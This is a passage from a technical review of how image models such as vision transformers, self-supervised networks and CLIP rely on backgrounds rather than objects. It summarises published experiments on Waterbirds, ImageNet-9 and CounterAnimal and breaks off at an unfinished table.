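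Failed aggregation explains many errors, but it may not explain much of the decline in accuracy as objects and backgrounds become less related. Found-but-lost errors increased only modestly, and most of the additional errors were images in which fewer than 20 patches, often hardly any, identified the object.

To find out how many errors they could reverse, Bersch and colleagues replaced the model's first choice with its second when three conditions held:

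- The two scores were close.
- In the second-to-last layer, the patches supporting the second choice were closer together than those supporting the first.
- The two classes were not near neighbours in the ranking of classes.

This rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but turned 456 correct predictions into errors, for a net accuracy gain of 5.7 points. The gain would probably be smaller on new images because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 75,000 images. Accuracy improved over the whole range of distances, so the rule helps with related backgrounds as well as misleading ones.

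The same thresholds worked less well on four other transformers:

| Model | Final step | Accuracy before | Found-but-lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | class token | 57.2% | 14.1% | 5.7 points |
| ViT-S/16 | class token | 46.3% | 5.7% | 0.9 points |
| ViT-L/16 | class token | 58.7% | 8.2% | 1.1 points |
| DeiT-B/16 | class token | 52.5% | 8.3% | 1.9 points |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | average of patches | 51.9% | 14.9% | 1.9 points |

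The last model has no class token, but it has the highest share of found-but-lost errors, so replacing the class token with an average is not enough to avoid the problem. Bersch and colleagues did not run the analysis on convolutional networks, so it is unknown whether these networks lose objects in the same way.

### Changing the final step

Other changes to the final step might help more. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) changed this step in CLIP and called the result CLIPpy. Its image encoder uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature over all patches. During training, each feature's error signal therefore goes to a single patch instead of spreading over the whole image. They suggest that this pushes the model to link a word such as "bird" to the place where the bird is, because the bird is what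 images captioned with that word have in common.

They tested CLIPpy on the Waterbirds test images without any training on the dataset, alongside a standard CLIP that they had trained themselves.

| Bird | Model | Usual background | Other background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | CLIP | 80.2% | 48.1% | 32.1 points |
| Waterbird | CLIPpy | 76.9% | 74.9% | 2.0 points |
| Landbird | CLIP | 71.7% | 38.8% | 32.9 points |
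| Landbird | CLIPpy | 84.1% | 80.0% | 4.1 points |

This reduction in background reliance is real whichever scale is used to measure it. For waterbirds, the log-odds drop shrank from 1.47 to 0.11, while accuracy on the usual background fell slightly. A model that had only become better at recognising birds would have improved on both backgrounds.

Pooling may not fully explain CLIPpy's Waterbirds result, because CLIPpy also started from different weights. Its image encoder began with weights from DINO, a self-supervised model, and its text encoder with weights from a pretrained language model, while the standard CLIP began with random weights. Ranasinghe and colleagues compared pooling methods with the same starting weights, but only on ImageNet and on locating objects, not on Waterbirds. With 12 million training pairs, replacing the class token with max pooling lowered ImageNet accuracy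 from 46.0% to 42.3% and raised the overlap between predicted and true object regions from 4.0% to 50.8%. Pooling is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the Waterbirds result.

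## Self-supervised image models

Starting from DINO's self-supervised weights may have helped CLIPpy on Waterbirds, but self-supervised training is not an obvious way to reduce background reliance. In a photograph of a cow in a meadow, no label marks the cow as the important part, and several common training methods can reward a network for encoding the meadow.

### Two crops of one photograph

Contrastive training teaches a network to recognise when two pieces of an image come from the same photograph. Each training step has three parts.

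1. A program cuts two random crops from a photograph and alters their colours.
2. The network turns each crop into a vector.
3. The loss rewards similar vectors for the two crops and dissimilar vectors for crops of other photographs, called negatives.

The loss is

loss = −ln[ e^(s/τ) ÷ (e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(sₖ/τ)) ]

where s is the similarity between the two crops, sₖ is the similarity between the first crop and the k-th negative, and τ is a constant that sets how much differences in similarity count.

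*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2021) allowed crops that cover as little as 8% of the image. If a cow fills a fifth of the picture, many crops will show only meadow. Suppose one crop shows the cow on some grass, the other shows only grass, and there are three negatives. A network that represents only animals cannot match the second crop to the first, so it scores all four candidates equally and its loss is ln 4, or 1.39. A network that represents grass might give the matching crop a similarity of 0.9 and each negative 0.1. With τ at 0.2, its loss is 0.05.

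Training therefore strengthens the features that describe grass. It also pulls the vector for a crop of bare grass towards the vector for a crop of a cow on grass, because the loss is lower when the two vectors are similar. The same happens with objects that often appear together. If one crop shows a giraffe and the other a zebra, the network learns to give them similar vectors.

Supervised training also uses random crops, so it sometimes pairs a patch of bare meadow with the label "cow". But it gives a cow on a beach and a cow in a pasture the same target. Contrastive training treats them as different images and pushes their representations apart, and the background is a convenient way to distinguish them.

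Negatives can also discourage a network from relying on the background. If another photograph in the comparison shows a similar meadow, grass no longer identifies the match. MoCo-v2, a widely used contrastive method, compares each crop with 65,536 negatives. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, speculate that some of these share the crop's background and so have this effect. Two related methods, BYOL and SwAV, have no such negatives. BYOL trains a network to predict the vector of one crop from the other, and SwAV trains it to predict from one crop which cluster of images the other belongs to.

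### Self-distillation and masked images

DINO uses self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks receive different crops of the same photograph, and the loss applies only to the class token. The shared-crop argument applies here too, because a student given a crop of only meadow must predict the teacher's output for a crop that may contain a cow.

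Masked-image training hides patches of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in. The masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the missing pixels. It never has to match a crop of meadow to a crop of a cow, but its loss doesn't favour the object either, because errors in the grass count as much as errors in the animal. The visible surroundings also help it predict what a hidden patch contains. DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine self-distillation between crops with the prediction of hidden patches, but they predict the teacher's features for those patches instead of pixels.

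Ryali and colleagues found some evidence that comparing crops is the problem. They changed the backgrounds of some training images, which improved the ImageNet accuracy of MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The same changes improved supervised training by at most 0.2 points and did not help RotNet, a self-supervised method that predicts how far an image has been rotated. But RotNet is a weak comparison because it used a much older network and reached only 36.1% accuracy.

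There is little evidence that masked-image training reduces background reliance more than contrastive training does. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 19.2% for SimCLR, a contrastive method, and 17.6% for MAE, a masked-image method. Their overall accuracies were 76.2% and 74.9%, both below the 77.8% that a classifier would score by always answering "landbird", since 4,510 of the 5,794 test birds are landbirds. Neither model seems to have learned much about the birds, so these results are weak evidence of how the two kinds of training affect background reliance.

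### Measured background gaps

Ryali and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each method, trained a linear probe on the frozen features, and tested the resulting models on ImageNet-9. They also tested a supervised ResNet-50. The last column is computed from their accuracies.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Own-class background | Random-class background | Gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
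| Supervised | 76.4% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points | 0.51 |
| BYOL | 72.7% | 86.2% | 79.6% | 6.6 points | 0.47 |
| SwAV | 72.2% | 82.2% | 71.3% | 10.9 points | 0.62 |
| MoCo-v2 | 67.7% | 81.8% | 70.7% | 11.1 points | 0.62 |

MoCo-v2 and SwAV have larger gaps than the supervised network, but they are less accurate on ImageNet, by 8.7 and 4.2 points, and Ryali and colleagues did not match the models for accuracy. On the log-odds scale, MoCo-v2 and the supervised network differ by only 0.11. Two supervised ResNet-50s can differ by more than that, since the one Xiao and colleagues tested had a log-odds gap of 0.37, compared with 0.51 here.

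BYOL matches the supervised network's 86.2% accuracy on own-class backgrounds and does slightly better on random-class ones. Training without labels therefore does not always increase background reliance. BYOL and SwAV have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but very different gaps, so the choice of self-supervised method may matter as much as the absence of labels.

These gaps depend on training length. When Ryali and colleagues extended BYOL from 300 to 1,000 passes through the data, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but its background gap grew from 6.6 to 9.1 points and it lost its small advantage over the supervised network. SwAV's gap also grew slightly, to 11.4 points, while MoCo-v2's shrank to 10.0.

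Mo and colleagues trained smaller ResNet-18s only on the photographs of ImageNet-9 and found gaps of 20.6 points for MoCo-v2 and 21.3 for BYOL. They did not test a supervised network in this experiment, but Xiao and colleagues had trained a supervised ResNet-50 on the smaller ImageNet-9 set, and its gap was 20.2 points. Its accuracy on untouched photographs was 86.0%, compared with 89.2% for MoCo-v2 and 87.3% for BYOL. The log-odds gaps were 0.89 for the supervised network and about 1.0 for both MoCo-v2 and BYOL. This is the closest available match in accuracy, and the gaps differ only a little, although the comparison mixes two studies and two sizes of network.

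Other tests favour supervised training more clearly. Moayeri and colleagues found lower relative foreground sensitivity in contrastive models than in supervised ones. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) pretrained networks on data with spurious cues and found that supervised features predicted the true class better than those from SimCLR and a similar method, SimSiam. The paper notes that the comparison is unfair because supervised pretraining uses the labels.

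### Recognising an object from its background alone

In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) devised a test to tell whether a network associates water with waterbirds in general or associates one particular patch of water with the black swan in the same photograph.

Meehan et al. (2023) split ImageNet's training photographs into three sets, A, B and X, and trained one model on A and another on B. From each photograph in A with boxes drawn around the objects, they cut out the largest crop that touched no box. They used the model trained on A to turn this background crop into a vector, then found the photographs in X with the most similar vectors. The most common label among those photographs was their prediction for the missing object. They repeated the procedure with the model trained on B, whose training data did not include the photograph. If both predictions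 are correct, the scene is probably typical for the object. If only the prediction from the model trained on A is correct, that model has probably memorised the photograph.

The model trained on B guessed far better than chance, which shows that the scene predicts the class, but the model trained on A did much better. With VICReg, another method that matches crops, the model trained on A was right nearly 95% of the time on the 1% of photographs where it was most confident. After 1,000 passes through the data, in more than 15% of the photographs, only the model trained on A could name the object. In under 5%, only the model trained on B could, presumably by chance, so Meehan and colleagues estimate that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training photographs in this way.

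The measure of memorisation was the difference in accuracy between the two models on the fifth of photographs where each was most confident. It was about 9 points for a supervised network, 8 for BYOL, 10 for SimCLR, and more than 30 for VICReg and the similar method Barlow Twins. The supervised network was also the most accurate on ordinary photographs, at 61.1% with a linear probe, against 54% to 59% for the self-supervised methods. Accuracy cannot explain the differences among the self-supervised methods, because SimCLR and Barlow Twins had almost the same accuracy, yet Barlow Twins memorised about three times as much.

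Larger networks and networks trained for longer memorised more. VICReg's score rose from under 10 points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs made almost no difference. A model trained on billions of web images probably sees each one only a few times, so it may memorise much less than these networks did.

Memorisation confirms that matching crops can tie an object to its surroundings, but it differs from relying on the background in new photographs. Remembering which patch of water belongs to which swan does not help a network interpret a photograph of a different lake. Memorisation was also strongest in the projector, a small set of final layers that researchers usually discard after pretraining. Discarding it greatly reduced the score, though some photographs could still be partly reconstructed from the remaining layers.

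### Training-time remedies

**Changing the backgrounds.** Ryali and colleagues used a saliency detector, a program that marks the most noticeable object in an image, to separate foreground from background. They trained the detector without human labels, and a better one trained on human outlines made almost no difference to the results. They then tried three changes on a fraction of the training crops, typically 10% to 30%:

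- They replaced the background with plain grey.
- They replaced it with the background of another photograph.
- They gave the two matching crops different backgrounds and added a negative that had the first crop's background but a different object.

The last change, called background swapping, makes the background misleading, so a network that matches images by their backgrounds will choose the negative. Background swapping works only for methods that use negatives, such as MoCo-v2.

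| Method | Change in training | Random-class background | Gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | none | 70.7% | 11.1 points | 0.62 |
| MoCo-v2 | grey | 76.3% | 7.7 points | 0.49 |
| MoCo-v2 | swapped | 84.1% | 3.8 points | 0.32 |
| BYOL | none | 79.6% | 6.6 points | 0.47 |
| BYOL | random | 85.5% | 4.6 points | 0.43 |
| SwAV | none | 71.3% | 10.9 points | 0.62 |
| SwAV | grey | 77.1% | 9.0 points | 0.61 |

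Swapping backgrounds halved MoCo-v2's log-odds gap. With swapping, the network reached only 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet, less than the supervised network, but it beat the supervised network by 5.2 points on random-class backgrounds. A general improvement in object recognition could not easily produce that result. SwAV's log-odds gap barely changed, and its gap in percentage points shrank mostly because its accuracy improved on both kinds of background.

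Removing the background seems to help MoCo-v2 partly because it creates negatives with the same background as the matching crops. When Ryali and colleagues used a grey background in only one of the two matching crops, accuracy hardly changed, from 67.7% to 67.8%. When they used it in both, accuracy rose to 69.3%. MoCo-v2 reuses earlier crops as negatives, so in the second case some negatives also had grey backgrounds, and a grey background did not identify the match.

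Xiao and colleagues had nearly closed the gap of a supervised network by training it on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by almost 13 points. The self-supervised networks gained accuracy on ordinary photographs, perhaps because most of their training crops were unaltered.

**Cropping around the object.** Mo and colleagues replaced the saliency detector with a map from the contrastive network itself. A class activation map shows which regions of an image raise the score of a class. Their version shows, without using classes, which regions distinguish an image from others in the same batch. They drew boxes around these regions, picked one box at random and cut both training crops from it, so the two crops were more likely to show the same object.

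They tested this on COCO, whose photographs usually contain several objects. A linear probe on a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 improved from 77.6% to 84.1% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs stayed at about 84.6%. They did not report a background gap for this remedy. Human-drawn boxes lowered ImageNet-9 accuracy to 82.5%, possibly because they include small objects that are hard for the network to distinguish.

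A map from the network itself will include the background if the network uses the background to tell images apart. Mo and colleagues note that their maps of bird photographs marked the branches as well as the birds.

To reduce background reliance, Mo and colleagues blended each image with the background of another, using the map to decide how much of each pixel to keep. For comparison, they also cut out objects along human-drawn outlines and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They applied both methods when pretraining the ResNet-18s with gaps of about 21 points.

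| Method | Change in training | Random-class background | Gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | none | 60.3% | 20.6 points | 1.03 |
| MoCo-v2 | blending with the map | 66.9% | 17.2 points | 0.96 |
| MoCo-v2 | pasting with true outlines | 72.0% | 12.5 points | 0.75 |
| BYOL | none | 58.0% | 21.3 points | 1.02 |
| BYOL | blending with the map | 63.8% | 17.5 points | 0.90 |
| BYOL | pasting with true outlines | 70.5% | 14.4 points | 0.86 |

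Accurate outlines helped more than the map in both cases. Mo and colleagues blended the images because hard-edged pasting with the map's own outlines did not work well. Ryali and colleagues found that outline quality mattered much less, perhaps because their detector was already good.

Image generators offer an alternative to pasting. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) generates versions of each training image with different backgrounds and pretrains a ResNet-50 to match them. It then trains the network for the task, giving extra weight to the group it performs worst on. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 89.6% for the method without the matching stage, and 92.5% for the full method, so most of the improvement came from the other parts of the method.

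**Multi-crop training.** SwAV adds six small, low-resolution crops to the usual two large ones and trains the network to predict the large crops from the small ones. This should discourage the network from describing only the most distinctive part of an image. But small crops are also more likely to miss the object, and the results provide no evidence that they reduce background reliance. SwAV's gap was 4.3 points larger than BYOL's at almost the same accuracy. SwAV also uses clusters, unlike BYOL, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of multi-crop training.

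Small crops and background changes may work better together. When Ryali and colleagues let the small crops cover more of the image, ordinary SwAV failed to learn. With grey backgrounds in some of the large crops, the wider coverage raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.1% to 74.4%.

### DINOv2, DINOv3 and related models

There appears to be no published background gap for DINOv2 or DINOv3. The nearest result is for iBOT, which first combined self-distillation with hidden-patch prediction, as both models do. *iBOT* (2021) reports gains on all but one of the altered versions of ImageNet-9. *Learning from Memory* (2024) gives figures for a Base transformer. iBOT scored 89.7% on own-class backgrounds and 81.9% on random-class ones, a gap of 7.8 points (0.65 in log-odds). The paper's own method, MaSSL, which trains only the class token, had a gap of 7.2 points (0.63 in log-odds).

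The supervised Base transformer that Pinto and colleagues tested had a gap of 4.3 points and a log-odds gap of 0.50. It was trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, and fine-tuned, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of self-supervision. The results still suggest that self-distillation in a transformer is not enough to remove background reliance, and that hidden-patch prediction adds little protection.

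Other evidence is more favourable to DINOv2 but weaker. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) looked for groups of images that one model represents as similar and another does not. Among photographs of primates, DINO formed groups of siamangs on grass, of distant animals among branches, and of various species behind fences. DINOv2 grouped together siamangs photographed in many different places. The comparison is qualitative and covers few kinds of image.

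*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on frozen features from a single image per class. On Spawrious, where the test images swap the backgrounds that the classes had in training, randomly chosen training images gave 68.1% accuracy with DINOv2, 46.2% with CLIP and 31.8% with MoCo-v3. On Waterbirds, DINOv2 came last with 57.1%, against 71.9% for CLIP and 67.4% for MoCo-v3. A classifier cannot learn from one image per class whether the bird or the background determines the label, and the results vary by up to 13 points between runs.

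DINOv2 and DINOv3 are worse than DINO at separating objects from backgrounds without a trained classifier. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) grouped the patches of each image by the similarity of their vectors and checked whether one group matched the object. The Base versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 located the object in 47.7% and 42.5% of photographs from one standard collection, well below DINO's rate.

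Lin and colleagues traced this to a fixed spatial pattern in the patch vectors, which appears even when the input is random noise. When they scaled the pattern down, the two models located the object in 65.4% and 68.1% of photographs. In controlled training runs, the pattern stayed strong through the last layers only when the loss included hidden-patch prediction. Lin and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict hidden patches learns strong priors about their content.

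This is not evidence that DINOv3 relies more on backgrounds when it classifies an image, because grouping by similarity gives every feature equal weight, whereas a linear probe can learn to ignore the fixed pattern. Similarity between patches and the class token is also hard to interpret for these models. Shi and colleagues found that the patch most similar to the summary of the whole image lay inside the object's bounding box in 45.3% of images for a DINO transformer and 71.1% for a DINO ResNet. Their masking test on a supervised transformer showed that such high-similarity patches can be unimportant to the prediction.

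The broadest recent test concerns the other objects in a scene, which count as background for the labelled one. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical a pair of objects is by how often they appear together in COCO:

typicality = ln[ p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b)) ] ÷ −ln p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. The score runs from −1 for objects that never appear together to 1 for objects that always do. If toasters appeared in 0.2% of images, microwaves in 1% and both in 0.1%, the score would be 0.57.

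One study compared accuracy on objects in typical and atypical contexts, using five families of models that included DINOv2 and DINOv3. All five families did worse in atypical contexts, by 5 to 11 points on real photographs. More pretraining data did not narrow the gap. Larger models had a smaller gap, but still had one. The typical and atypical sets contain different photographs, so some of the gap may come from differences in the objects' size or pose.

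To get more control, Gairola and colleagues used an image generator to create 5,523 scenes, including some with pairs of objects that never occur together in COCO's training photographs. Most of the scenes vary which objects appear together, and only one tier changes the background alone. They also tried pasting extra objects into training images, favouring unusual combinations. This reduced the gap by up to 23.0 points on the generated scenes but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs.

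## Image-text models trained on web data

Image-text models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned photographs. A caption often identifies the object in a photograph, such as a cow, which self-supervised training does not do. But the caption may also mention the background, such as a meadow, so training on captions could weaken or strengthen a model's reliance on backgrounds.

### What captions might teach

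Training on captions such as "a cow on the beach" encourages a model to represent the animal and the scene separately, because it has to distinguish that caption from both "a dog on the beach" and "a cow in a field". Web photographs also show objects in more settings than ImageNet does. If photographs captioned with the word "cow" show pastures, barns, markets and beaches, the animal is the only thing they have in common.

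However, many captions name only the animal. If most photographs captioned "cow" show grass, the model can lower its loss by moving its vector for grass closer to its vector for the word "cow", because grass alone rules out nearly all the wrong captions in a batch. Zero-shot classification does not weaken this link. The prompt "a photo of a cow" does not mention a place, but the vector for a photograph of a cow on a beach still includes the beach, and it may lie closer to the word "seal" than to "cow".

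Training on captions doesn't by itself prevent background reliance. The standard CLIP that Ranasinghe and colleagues trained lost about 32 points of accuracy on Waterbirds when land birds were shown on water and water birds on land. But that model was small compared with other web-trained models, and Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. CounterAnimal tests larger models on real photographs.

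### CounterAnimal

CLIP does very well on shifted versions of ImageNet such as ObjectNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that this is weak evidence of robustness, because those test sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet models and CLIP's web data may include similar photographs. They built a test around CLIP's weaknesses instead.

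1. They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and ambiguous photographs, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame.
3. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand, using 14 types such as water, snow, grass, road and human.
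4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's easy group and the one with the lowest became its hard group.

The CLIP model in the last step was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs. It chose among the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The result was 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

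Wang and colleagues then tested other models. The table shows CLIP models of two sizes, trained on five datasets, and three classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are filtered datasets of about one and two billion pairs, while LAION-2B is larger and only loosely filtered. The last column is computed from the accuracies.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Log-odds drop |
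|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 points | 0.91 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 0.88 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 points | 0.73 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 points | 0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 points | 0.86 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 points | 0.90 |
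| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 0.86 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points | 0.90 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 0.74 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 points | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points | 0.63 |
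| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models lose less accuracy on the hard photographs, that five times as much data of the same kind barely helps, and that better-filtered data does help. All three conclusions hold when the drop is measured in percentage points, but filtering has no consistent effect on the drop in log-odds. A ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B is 12 points more accurate on the easy photographs and 17 points more accurate on the hard ones than one trained on LAION-2B, but the log-odds drop is almost the same, at 0.86 for DFN-2B and 0.88 for LAION-2B. The clearest exception to this pattern is the Large model trained on DataComp-1B.

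The comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models gives the same result after the change of scale. The CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B and the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels both classify 85.0% of the easy photographs correctly, but the CLIP model is 4.4 points worse on the hard ones. If CLIP were more robust to backgrounds in general, it should do better on the hard photographs. The ImageNet models have an advantage, since they learned from about 1,300 labelled photographs of each class while CLIP had only the class names. That explains their high accuracy, but not why their accuracy drops less from easy to hard photographs than that of equally accurate CLIP models.

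### Why caption matching can learn the background

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that CLIP's training objective does not protect against background correlations. In their simplified setting, two numbers generate each image and its caption. The first describes the object and has mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, with standard deviation σ. The second describes the background and has mean +μ or −μ, with standard deviation s. The sign of this second mean matches the class with probability p.

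They consider linear encoders trained with a simplified version of CLIP's loss. If p is close to 1 and μ is at least (σ² + 2) ÷ 2, then, for images whose background contradicts the object,

error ≥ 1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) ÷ √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the formula omits a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. Suppose σ = 1, s = 0.5, μ = 2 and p is almost 1. Then κ = −1/2.5 = −0.4, and the model is wrong on at least 65.5% of images with a misleading background. A matching formula gives an accuracy of at least 97.7% when the background agrees with the object.

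The model fails because the caption carries information about both the object and the background, and training aligns whatever varies together in the image and caption. This argument applies only when the background is a strong feature and almost always agrees with the class, which is rarely true of web photographs. A supervised classifier would also learn to use such a background, so this doesn't mean captions are worse than labels.

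An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They made ColoredCOCO, a dataset in which each of nine kinds of object has its own background colour in 80% of the training images. They fine-tuned CLIP on it with captions that named only the object, and with captions that also named the background colour. Neither kind of caption made the model clearly more robust to a change of colours than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. Naming the background should have helped the model separate it from the object, so the result is evidence against the most optimistic view of how much captions help, at least when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on a small set of images.

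Another experiment simulated perfect captions to check whether CLIP's weak language understanding was to blame. On test data with the correlation reversed, contrastive and supervised training differed by at most about 4 points, and neither was consistently better.

### The model that chose the groups

CounterAnimal's groups come from the mistakes of one CLIP model, which favours models that make different mistakes. Chance alone would produce some of the drop. The groups average about 146 photographs each. With that many photographs of an animal on each of five backgrounds, a model with a true accuracy of 60% on every background would still have measured accuracies that vary by about 4 points either way. The highest would exceed the lowest by about 9 points on average, which is more than the 5-point threshold for keeping an animal.

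The ViT-B/32 used to choose the groups has the largest drop of any CLIP model, 30.2 points. When Wang and colleagues changed only the prompt, from a single one to the average of 80, the drop shrank to 23.5 points. They conclude that their procedure mainly overfitted the prompt.

They also repeated the selection with an ImageNet ResNet-50 instead of CLIP and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table compares the accuracy drops on the two versions.

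| Model | Groups chosen with CLIP | Groups chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.0 points | 16.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 14.4 points | 14.6 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 9.4 points | 11.8 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 points | 18.4 points |
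| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 points | 12.7 points |

The ranking reverses, with the two ViT-B/16 models that were equal on the easy photographs now dropping by 14.6 points (CLIP with DFN-2B) and 18.4 points (ImageNet). The CounterAnimal results therefore can't establish that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do, and the CounterAnimal-I results can't establish the opposite.

Noise is not the whole explanation, however. Choosing the groups with a ResNet-50 also increased the drops of the ImageNet ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-L by more than half, although neither was used to choose them. Models trained on the same data seem to have difficulty with the same groups. For ostriches, the hard background was water when chosen with CLIP and rock when chosen with the ResNet-50. For vultures, both models gave the same pair, sky and tree.

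A fairer test would choose the groups by how often each pairing appears in the training data. Wang and colleagues estimated these frequencies afterwards by searching LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same project, for each animal and counting the backgrounds in the 100 closest images. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals they list, but for arctic foxes, grass (the hard background) appeared 26 times and snow (the easy one) 23 times.

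Another problem is that some animals change color with the seasons. The arctic fox is white in winter and brown in summer, so a fox on grass usually looks different from a fox on snow. The same is true of the ptarmigan, a bird whose easy and hard backgrounds are also snow and grass. For such animals, a fall in accuracy from snow to grass could come entirely from the change in the animal's appearance.

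### Two audits of the gap

If backgrounds cause the gap between the easy and hard photographs, removing the backgrounds should close it. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this with a segmentation program that outlines every object in a photograph. For each outline, they turned everything outside it grey, cropped the image to the object and enlarged it. They scored every version with CLIP and kept the one with the highest probability for the true label.

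With OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. If the outlines are right, the remaining 8.5 points can't come from the background, so the animals in the hard photographs must be harder to recognise. Using the true label to pick the outline could have biased the result by favouring outlines around scenery that hints at the answer, but this seems not to have mattered much. When a rule based on the uncertainty of five CLIP models picked the outline without the label, the gap was 8.8 points. In a sample of 100 Waterbirds images, the label-based rule chose something other than the bird only five times.

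The 6.5 points that disappeared are probably an upper estimate of the background's effect in this model, because cropping also enlarges the animal. That helps more on the hard photographs if the animals in them are smaller.

Higher accuracy also narrows a gap measured in percentage points. This happened in a second experiment with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as an extra input but still sees the background. With the outlines, its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy photographs and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard ones. The gap narrowed from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but the log-odds gap grew slightly, from 0.84 to 0.88.

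For some models, masking the background hardly changed the gap. It stayed at around 10 points for the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and around 6 points for a larger model trained on DFN-5B, a bigger filtered collection. The DataComp model is the same size as OpenAI's, and before masking its gap was smaller by about the amount that masking removed from the OpenAI model's gap. This suggests that curated data had already removed most of the background's effect, leaving mainly the difference in the animals. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion about data quality better than the raw drops do.

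Agarwal and colleagues attribute an even smaller part of the gap to the background, about 1.4 of 14.5 points. Their attribution method traced only 6.23% of a CLIP ViT-B/16's errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group to the background. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, judged that the true and predicted classes look alike in 60.4% of the errors. In a typical case, CLIP called a jaguar a cheetah while attending to the animal.

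One audit attributes about a tenth of the gap to the background, and the other more than two fifths. They used models of different sizes, and the attribution method probably underestimates the effect of the background. Both found that most of the gap comes from something else.

CLIP still relies on backgrounds when they suggest the wrong class. Rubinstein and colleagues found that masking raised the worst-group accuracy of the same ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%. On ImageNet-9 images with random-class backgrounds, masking raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.2%, removing about two fifths of the errors. By contrast, the grass and trees in CounterAnimal are just less usual places for an animal, and few of them strongly suggest another class.

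### A comparison of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues tested models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one misleading cue, and on UrbanCars, which has two. The table shows rank correlations between the models' properties and their scores.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
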